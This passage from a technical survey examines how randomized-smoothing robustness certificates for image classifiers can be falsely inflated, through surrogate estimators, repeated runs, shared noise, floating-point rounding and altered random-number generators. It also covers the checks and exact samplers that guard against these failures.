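If the new input comes from the same distribution as the M old ones, its difference is equally likely to take any position in the sorted list, so it exceeds d with probability at most γ. The Clopper–Pearson bound fails with probability β, so q − d is at most p_A with probability at least 1 − β − γ.

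This proof is correct, but its probability is taken over random new inputs, while the probability in CERTIFY is taken over the noise and holds for every input separately. The surrogate gives the same answer each time, so an image whose share it overestimates gets a false radius on every run. The guarantee also allows failures to be concentrated in one kind of image, such as dark photographs, as long as they are rare enough overall.

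The bound also may not hold among the inputs that receive a certificate. *RRISE* includes a corollary that if q − d is above 1/2, the certificate is right with probability at least 1 − β − γ. The proof shows only that at most a fraction β + γ of all inputs receive false certificates. If half of all inputs receive a certificate and β + γ = 0.25, as many as half of the certificates could be false.

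The main experiments use β + γ = 0.25, which is 250 times the usual failure probability. The sampling methods compared also use α = 0.25, but the two settings are not equivalent. A surrogate that fails can be wrong by any amount, while a sampling bound that fails is typically too high by about 0.002 with 10,000 votes and p_A = 0.9.

The correction d becomes very large at stricter levels. The table gives its reported values and the largest radius each allows, which is σΦ⁻¹(1 − d) because q can't exceed 1. The last column gives the radius cap for 10,000 real votes at α = 0.01.

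| Data set and σ | β + γ = 0.25 | β + γ = 0.05 | β + γ = 0.01 | Cap with 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, 0.25 | d = 0.00, no practical limit | d = 0.07, radius 0.37 | d = 0.28, radius 0.15 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | d = 0.02, radius 0.51 | d = 0.22, radius 0.19 | d = 0.40, radius 0.06 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.10 | d = 0.16, radius 0.10 | d = 0.57, none | d = 0.76, none | 0.33 |
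| Tiny ImageNet, 0.10 | d = 0.10, radius 0.13 | d = 0.45, radius 0.01 | d = 0.66, none | 0.33 |

If d is above 0.5, no input can receive a certificate. Yet RRISE's reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 33.91% at every level, including the two where d is 0.57 and 0.76. The figures for at least those two levels therefore can't include the correction. This casts doubt on the main result, that RRISE comes within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy from 10,000 real votes, because that comparison uses the same 33.91%.

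### Under attack

The guarantee for RRISE assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration inputs. The paper lists distribution shift as a limitation and suggests monitoring or recalibration. But an attacker chooses inputs to make the surrogate fail, and no set of ordinary images represents such inputs.

A correct certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier g keeps its label within the radius, but RRISE returns the label of the surrogate, an ordinary network whose label an attacker may be able to flip with a tiny change to the input. Suppose the surrogate and g both label a photograph "cat", and the certified radius is 0.1. After a change of size 0.05, g still returns "cat", but the surrogate may return "fox" with a high share and a positive radius.

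A service could get the label by running PREDICT on each input, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do. This takes perhaps 100 forward passes and restores the protection for the label, but an attacker could still inflate the reported radius. A developer who only wants to estimate the robustness of many unaltered inputs does not face this problem.

### When a surrogate pays for itself

RRISE needs 10,000 noisy copies of each training image, as many as one ordinary certificate uses in the same experiments. Training the surrogate on them adds almost no computation. The surrogate therefore starts to save computation after about as many queries as there are training images: 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 60,000 for FashionMNIST and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

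The paper gives break-even points of about 210,000 and 180,000 queries on CIFAR-10 against two methods that adapt the number of samples to the input. Both figures appear to be mistaken. According to the text, the methods use 5,883 and 7,281 copies per input, which would put the break-even points at about 85,000 and 69,000. The published figures match looser settings of the same methods, which use 2,373 and 2,758 copies. None of these comparisons reflects the difference in guarantee.

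### Passing the noise through a formula

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS) requires neither a surrogate nor noisy copies. Its authors claim that it preserves formal guarantees and also works for networks trained without noise. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the network once on the clean image. Record the features, which are the numbers entering the last layer, and their rate of change with respect to each pixel.
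2. Treat the features as if they changed linearly with the noise. Gaussian noise in the image then produces approximately Gaussian class scores, whose mean and covariance have a formula. The covariance also includes an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
3. Replace the distribution of the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. This replacement is called the Laplace bridge.
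4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the top class has the largest number, and apply Clopper–Pearson to the count.

The draws in step 4 take little time because they don't run the network. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, LBS took 0.7 seconds per image and standard smoothing took 9.8. On ImageNet, LBS took 10.8 seconds and standard smoothing took 123.5. The speedup was larger on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, the time for a small network fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds, a factor of 494.

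The confidence bound in step 4 covers only the randomness of the Dirichlet draws. More draws would give a more precise estimate of the Dirichlet distribution, but the certificate depends on how often f returns the top class on noisy images, and LBS uses no noisy images.

Two approximations separate the questions, and neither has a usable error bound. The linear approximation in step 2 assumes that the noise is small, but at σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 28, while the radii in question are around 1. Networks are far from linear over distances as large as the noise norm.

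For step 3, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* contains a theorem that the Gaussian-based distribution and the Dirichlet distribution are close. The theorem assumes the covariance of the scores is small, and its bound includes a constant that the algorithm never computes or subtracts from p_low. The proof also chooses Dirichlet parameters that match both the mean and the covariance, but the algorithm uses a different formula. A Dirichlet distribution over K classes has only K parameters, so in general it can't match both.

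The published results suggest that most of the certificates are false. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 for networks trained without noise.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| LBS | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

The paper presents this as an improvement, but changing the estimation method can't change p_A, which is a property of the network and the noise. With 100,000 votes, standard sampling misses a majority class only if its true probability is between about 0.500 and 0.505. If both rows describe the same network, f therefore gives the correct class a probability of at most about one half on more than 90% of the images, while LBS reports a probability above one half on most of those images.

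LBS probably measures the clean network rather than the smoothed one. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the image, and smoothing has no effect on a linear classifier. The LBS radius is therefore roughly the distance at which that approximation would change its label, and the real network may change its label much closer to the image.

### Using a prediction without trusting it

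A fast estimate of p_A can still reduce sampling safely if it affects only how the procedure samples. The procedure can use the estimate instead of the selection batch to choose the candidate class, and also to decide how many votes to draw, which inputs to certify first, and which to skip.

A surrogate's prediction can also set the stakes in the betting test that decides whether an input is certifiable at a fixed radius. At σ = 1 and α = 0.001, certifying a radius of 2 takes 459 unanimous votes if the player learns the stakes from the votes, but 302 if the player bases every stake on a surrogate's prediction of 0.9999.

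If the prediction is wrong, the player loses money and the test takes longer, but the chance of a false certificate is still at most α. One dissenting vote multiplies this player's wealth by 0.0044, and recovering the loss takes about 240 more votes. To limit this loss, the procedure can give half the starting money to each player and add their winnings. An input with unanimous votes then needs about 330 votes, and an input with a bad prediction needs only slightly more votes than it would without the surrogate.

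### Trying every noise value

Sampling is unnecessary if the noise has only a few possible values, since a program can run f on the input with each one and compute the vote shares exactly. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi did this in 2020 with column smoothing, a defence against adversarial patches. A patch attack can change every pixel inside a small square by any amount, but none outside it.

Column smoothing hides all of an image except a narrow band of adjacent columns, and the base classifier f predicts the class from that band. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, and a band that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so there are exactly 32 bands. The smoothed classifier runs f on each band and returns the class with the most votes.

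A patch can change a vote only if it overlaps the band. A patch m pixels wide overlaps at most m + s − 1 bands that are each s columns wide. With m = 5 and s = 4, that is 8 of the 32 bands. In the worst case, the attacker moves all 8 votes from the top class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. If the top class leads by more than 16 votes, no 5 × 5 patch anywhere in the image can change the label. When only two classes receive votes, the top class needs at least 25 of the 32 votes for this guarantee.

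This certificate takes 32 forward passes and holds with certainty for each input, so it needs no α or confidence bound and never abstains because of sampling error. Prediction uses the same 32 passes and always returns g's label. With 32 bands drawn at random instead, one would have to show that the top class's true vote share exceeds 24/32, and at α = 0.001 only a unanimous sample would be enough.

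The amount of computation grows with the number of noise values. A 224-pixel-wide ImageNet image has 224 bands, which is manageable. If f received a small square block instead of a band, there would be one block for each of the 50,176 pixel positions, and enumerating them would take about half as much computation as a standard certificate. Using bands lowers accuracy because f has to classify an object from a thin strip of the picture.

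Enumeration does not work for Gaussian noise and the L2 norm. If a developer fixed 100,000 Gaussian noise vectors and reused them for every input, the vote would be exact and repeatable, but the radius theorem would no longer apply. The theorem relies on the noise distributions around x and x + δ overlapping almost completely when δ is small. Two copies of a fixed set of 100,000 points, one shifted by δ, will generally have no point in common, so f could behave completely differently on the shifted set. Column smoothing avoids this because a patch leaves most of the 32 views unchanged.

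## When the statistical guarantee does not hold

The failure probability α is correct only if the developer runs the procedure exactly as the proof describes. The proof assumes that:

- each noise vector is an independent draw from the Gaussian distribution whose σ appears in the radius formula;
- the developer settles the network, the noise level, the candidate class and the number of votes before seeing the estimation votes;
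- the developer computes one bound per input and reports the result, whatever it is;
- the network treats every noisy copy alike, whatever copies it received before.

A confidence sequence relaxes the rule about the number of votes, and the randomized bound adds one more draw, which the developer may make only once. Voráček and Hein give an example that violates the last condition, a base classifier that returns class 0 for its first million calls and class 1 afterwards. Certifying the same photograph at the start and again after a million calls would produce two different labels, both with the largest possible radius.

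### Rerunning until an input passes

Suppose an input's true p_A is just below the value needed for a target radius, so that any certificate at that radius is false. One run certifies it with probability close to α. If a developer reruns the procedure with fresh noise and keeps any success, the chance of a false certificate after k runs is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ,

which is at most kα. The Bonferroni correction, which runs each try with α/k, solves this. The table uses α = 0.001 and 100,000 votes per try.

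| Tries k | Chance of a false certificate, uncorrected | Corrected α per try | Radius cap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 3.81σ |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.00033 | 3.77σ |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.0001 | 3.74σ |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.00001 | 3.68σ |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.000001 | 3.64σ |

Correcting for ten tries reduces the radius only slightly, from 1.145 to 1.141 in the earlier example with 99,000 of 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5.

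A cheat who reruns certification until an input passes can gain more when each run uses fewer votes. With 100,000 votes and a target radius of σ, an input with p_A = 0.84 passes in roughly one run in 100,000. Its true radius is 0.995σ, so the false certificate overstates the radius by only half a percent. With 100 votes and the same target radius, an input with p_A = 0.80 passes about once in 53,000 runs, and its true radius is only 0.84σ. Those 53,000 runs use about as many forward passes as 53 standard certificates, so anyone with a GPU can inflate small-sample certificates this way.

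If the number of runs is fixed in advance, pooling the votes works better than picking the best run. Ten runs of 100,000 votes make one sample of a million, which needs only one bound at the full α and raises the cap on the certified radius to 4.35σ. Trial runs are harmless if the developer discards their votes and then certifies once with fresh noise. Reading several radii from one run doesn't count as repetition, because they all follow from the same lower bound.

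Publishing the random seed shows which noise the developer used, but not how many other seeds the developer tried first. Setting each seed by a rule announced beforehand, such as using the image's position in the test set, prevents the developer from choosing among seeds.

The same problem affects attempts to refute certificates. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein reported label-changing perturbations inside certified radii in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022). Voráček and Hein, who criticised this attack for relying on a majority vote, also point out that it refines its perturbation step by step and evaluates the smoothed classifier at each step. With enough candidates, one will look like a counterexample by luck. If a search tested 1,000 candidates with 100 votes each, and the two leading classes were almost tied at all of them, PREDICT would return a wrong label at least once in about 36%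 of searches. Retesting the final candidate with fresh votes at level α gives a valid test without any correction for the earlier candidates.

### Keeping the best of several noise levels

A developer might certify an input at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 and report the largest radius. Repetition is again part of the problem, and running each certificate with α/3 fixes that part.

Even with a statistical correction, the certificate can fail if the noise level with the largest radius is chosen separately for each input. Each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier, and after a small attack the largest radius may come from a classifier that the certificate does not cover. Methods that choose a scoring rule for each input have the same problem. The developer has to use one noise level for all inputs or certify the rule that chooses it, as the two-stage method of Sun, Mao and Vechev does.

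A milder version of this issue occurs in published summaries. Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy on ImageNet at the best noise level for each radius, including 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. Each figure is valid, but no single classifier in their experiments achieves both. The 49% belongs to the classifier with σ = 0.25, and the 12% belongs to the one with σ = 1, which reaches only 38% at radius 0.5.

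### Many inputs at once

Since α applies to each input separately, 10,000 certificates at α = 0.001 may include up to ten false ones on average. In the worst case, if sampling is independent across images, at least one certificate is false in almost every test-set run, and more than 20 are false in about 0.16% of runs.

A developer who wants all 10,000 certificates to be correct with probability 99.9% can run each at α = 0.0000001. The radius cap then falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ, and the 1.145 in the earlier example becomes 1.133. These reductions are small, but few people need this stronger guarantee, because certified accuracy is a share of the test set and a few false certificates barely change it.

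Cohen and colleagues bound the effect on that share in their Theorem 6, the formula given earlier for converting approximate certified accuracy into a guaranteed figure. The proof divides the m test inputs into good ones, which the smoothed classifier g really does label correctly and robustly at radius r, and bad ones. CERTIFY counts each bad input as a success with probability at most α. Bernstein's inequality, applied to the independent runs, then limits how many bad inputs it counts. With probability at least 1 − ρ, that number is at most

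αm_bad + √(2m_bad α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3,

where m_bad is the unknown number of bad inputs. Subtracting this from the observed count Y gives a lower bound on the number of good inputs. Replacing m_bad with m − m_good in the first term and with m under the square root leaves only known quantities, and solving for m_good gives the theorem.

For 500 images, with α = ρ = 0.001, the three terms are 0.5, 2.63 and 2.30 images, which together account for the drop from 49% to 48% given earlier. The exact binomial distribution gives a slightly tighter bound. With probability above 99.98%, at most four of the 500 images receive false certificates, so at least 241 of the 245 images that make up the 49% have valid certificates.

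Cohen and colleagues call this drop negligible, but that depends on α being small. The next table applies the theorem to the same 245 successes out of 500, with ρ = 0.001.

| α | False certificates expected, at most | False certificates allowed for | Guaranteed certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 48.0% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 15.6 | 46.3% |
| 0.05 | 25 | 45.4 | 42.0% |

The theorem also holds for only one radius at a time. A guarantee that covers all seven radii of a curve at once requires ρ/7 for each, which raises the allowance for false certificates by less than one when α = 0.001.

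### One set of noise for every image

To save time generating noise, Voráček and Hein suggest drawing 100,000 noise vectors once and using them for every test image. Each certificate remains valid because the noise is still random and independent of that image. But one unlucky set of vectors can now produce false certificates for many images at once. Voráček and Hein acknowledge this and remark that the literature does not require independent failures. This is true for approximate certified accuracy, but Theorem 6 requires failures to be independent.

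The classifier determines how strongly the failures are linked. For a linear base classifier, a noisy copy's vote depends only on the noise component perpendicular to the decision boundary. Two images near the same boundary lose votes on exactly the same noise samples, while images near boundaries at right angles to each other get independent votes. Unrelated photographs are probably closer to the second case, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

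Without independence across images, the guarantee bounds only the expected number of false certificates. For 10,000 images with shared noise and α = 0.001, that number is at most 10, so by Markov's inequality the probability of 200 or more false certificates is at most 5%. A developer can therefore subtract two percentage points from the certified accuracy and have 95% confidence in the result, but 99.9% confidence would require subtracting 100 points. Lowering α to 0.00001 reduces the deduction at 99.9% confidence to one point, but it also lowers the cap on the certified radius to 3.68σ.

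The noise must also be drawn after the inputs and the network are fixed. A test set chosen before the draw meets this condition, but a live service that reuses one stored set of noise for months does not, because an attacker who learns the set can search for an image on which those vectors give a misleading vote. The guarantee also fails if a developer keeps adjusting the network until it does well on the stored noise.

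### Certificates that rounding makes false

Computers store numbers with limited precision. A 32-bit single-precision number uses 23 bits for its digits, which gives about seven decimal digits. When a program adds a small noise value to a larger pixel value, the sum loses the last digits of the noise. Some results can therefore arise from one pixel value but not from another.

Voráček and Hein used floating-point rounding to build a base classifier for a single pixel. It takes the noisy value x, subtracts 210/255, adds 210/255 back, and returns class 1 if the result equals x exactly. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. In floating-point arithmetic, it returned 1 for all 100,000 noisy copies of a pixel with value 210/255, but for only 46% of the noisy copies of a black pixel (value 0).

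At σ = 0.5, the unanimous vote certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255 with Clopper–Pearson, or 1.26 with Hoeffding's bound, which their short program uses. The black pixel is 0.82 away and has the other label. Both certificates are therefore false, and more votes would only increase the radii.

The radius theorem relies on the noisy versions of two nearby images being hard to tell apart. Voráček and Hein found that rounding often gives at least about a 1% chance of telling two pixel values apart, even when they differ by no more than 2/255. If 1,536 of the 3,072 values in a noisy CIFAR-10 image each have a 99% chance of being compatible with the other image, the chance that all of them are is 0.99 to the power 1,536, or about 2 in 10 million. Among 100,000 noisy copies, there is about a 2% chance that any could have come from the other image. The votes at x then carry almost no information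 about the votes at x + δ.

Voráček and Hein used this to build a two-class classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The classifier checks whether a noisy image could have come from one of the stored test images and, if so, returns that image's label. Standard smoothing at σ = 1 certified all 1,000 images at radius 3, although each image has a perturbation of norm at most 1 that changes its label. They describe how a company could exploit this by combining the trick with an ordinary network for inputs that aren't close to a test image, and compare it to car makers whose engines detected emissions tests.

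Such a classifier has to be built deliberately, and Voráček and Hein found no substantial errors in the certificates of the ordinary networks they tested. Rounding therefore matters mostly when the person who supplies the network has a reason to cheat. But Voráček and Hein's construction needs only standard linear layers and a common activation function, so an auditor can't rule it out from the type of network.

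Rounding errors also affect certificates that do not use smoothing. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* describes a search for perturbations that exploit these errors, and reports successful attacks on exact certificates for linear classifiers and on a well-known verifier for neural networks. In its weaker threat model, only the computed norm of the perturbation has to be inside the certified radius. In the stronger model, the true norm must be inside it, and the attacks still succeeded, though less often. As a defence, the paper proposes interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up.

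### A sampler with exact arithmetic

Rounding the noisy image to a coarser grid is only a partial fix, because tiny errors can still occasionally change the network's input. Voráček and Hein estimate that, in single precision, the rounded input is certain to be unaffected by these errors for about 99.7% of noisy CIFAR-10 images but only about 86% of noisy ImageNet images. If every remaining copy counted as a vote against the top class, p_low could not exceed about 0.86 on ImageNet, which limits the radius to about 1.08σ. The software that generates the Gaussian noise also makes rounding errors, and these are uncontrolled.

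Their solution is to skip the addition and draw the rounded noisy pixel directly:

1. Put a rounding step in front of the network, so that every noisy pixel value becomes a whole number of brightness levels between −k and k + 255. The rounding step is part of the base classifier, so the radius theorem applies as before.
2. Compute the probability that Gaussian noise, after rounding, changes a pixel by each whole number of levels. Do this once, with software that can calculate to any precision.
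3. Turn these probabilities into thresholds, draw a random 64-bit whole number for each pixel, and read off the change from the thresholds it falls between.
4. Add the change to the pixel value. Both are whole numbers, so the sum is exact.

The outcome is uncertain only if the 64-bit number falls right at a threshold. Voráček and Hein calculate that the probability of this happening anywhere in the 150,528 values of each of 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image is below 4 in a million. The program can also detect these cases and count the affected copy as a vote against the top class.

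In the single-pixel example, the new procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, less than the distance of 0.82 to the black pixel. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, its certified accuracy for ordinary networks was always within one percentage point of standard smoothing's, and sometimes higher. The table shows the time per image on a V100 GPU.

| Data set and votes | Standard smoothing | Exact sampler, shared noise | Exact sampler, fresh noise |
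|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, 10,000 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Computing the thresholds adds four to six minutes, once per noise level. The extra time per image is negligible only with shared noise, which breaks the independence that Theorem 6 requires. With fresh noise, certification takes three times as long on CIFAR-10 and 15 times as long on ImageNet. Voráček and Hein regard the slow sampling as an implementation issue, so faster code may narrow the gap.

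The method suits images because their pixels already take whole-number levels. For other data, one can round the input to a grid and subtract the rounding distance from the certified radius. With 3,072 coordinates and a grid spacing of 1/1000, Voráček and Hein give a maximum rounding distance of about 0.055, but their formula gives 0.028.

### Noise with the wrong size or shape

Even the exact sampler assumes a supply of fair random bits, and the standard procedure assumes Gaussian noise of the stated size. An ordinary programming mistake can violate the second assumption. Most networks expect standardised images, made by subtracting the data set's mean from each colour value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.2 for CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues add the noise before standardising. If a developer reverses the order, noise with σ = 0.25 amounts to about 0.05 on the original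 pixel scale, and a reported radius of 0.5 is really about 0.1. All the votes are still genuine, and no statistical test on the noise would reveal the error.

Someone who controls the random number generator can cause similar damage on purpose. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* altered the noise used to certify 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, with 10,000 votes each. Replacing the Gaussian noise with its absolute value, which brightened every pixel, inflated the certified radius by more than half for 28% of the images on which the original and altered classifiers agreed. Of the 374 images classified correctly with Gaussian noise, 287 stayed correct, so a user watching only the accuracy could easily miss the change. Uniform noise inflated even more radii but left only 128 of the 374 correct.

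The paper then altered a widely used generator more subtly, making the noise slightly lopsided or giving it slightly too many values near zero. The mildest versions still inflated 7–9% of the radii by more than half. A much stronger change produced the largest inflation, a factor of 81. Factors this large probably come from images whose radius under unaltered noise is close to zero, where a tiny change in the vote share can multiply the radius.

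Detection depended on the test and on how much data it received:

- The randomness tests published by NIST, the US standards institute, examine the raw bits. Three of the 15 (frequency, cumulative sums and runs) flagged every altered generator when given a million bits at a time. For the mildest changes they needed more than 100,000 bits, although NIST recommends a minimum of only 100.
- The Shapiro–Wilk test checks whether numbers follow a bell curve. With 5,000 noise values, it flagged all but one of the lopsided and near-zero versions. The mildest near-zero version had a p-value of 0.045, above the threshold of 0.01 that NIST recommends for its own tests.
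- Other tests for normality caught different alterations, and none caught all of them reliably. One of them also rejected an unaltered generator.

The abstract's statement that the NIST tests fail to detect the attack therefore applies to the default settings, and a longer stream of bits exposes the attack. The paper recommends that a standard for machine learning include several tests designed for Gaussian noise, each using around 100,000 values. Continuous testing during operation is impractical, according to the paper, because the NIST suite takes hours to run.

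An auditor with access to the network can check more directly by certifying a sample of images again with a different, trusted generator. With 10,000 votes per run, the vote shares from two correct runs should rarely differ by more than 0.02. Comparing vote shares works better than comparing radii, because chance alone can produce huge ratios between radii near zero. The check also catches noise of the wrong size, provided the auditor writes the code that adds the noise.
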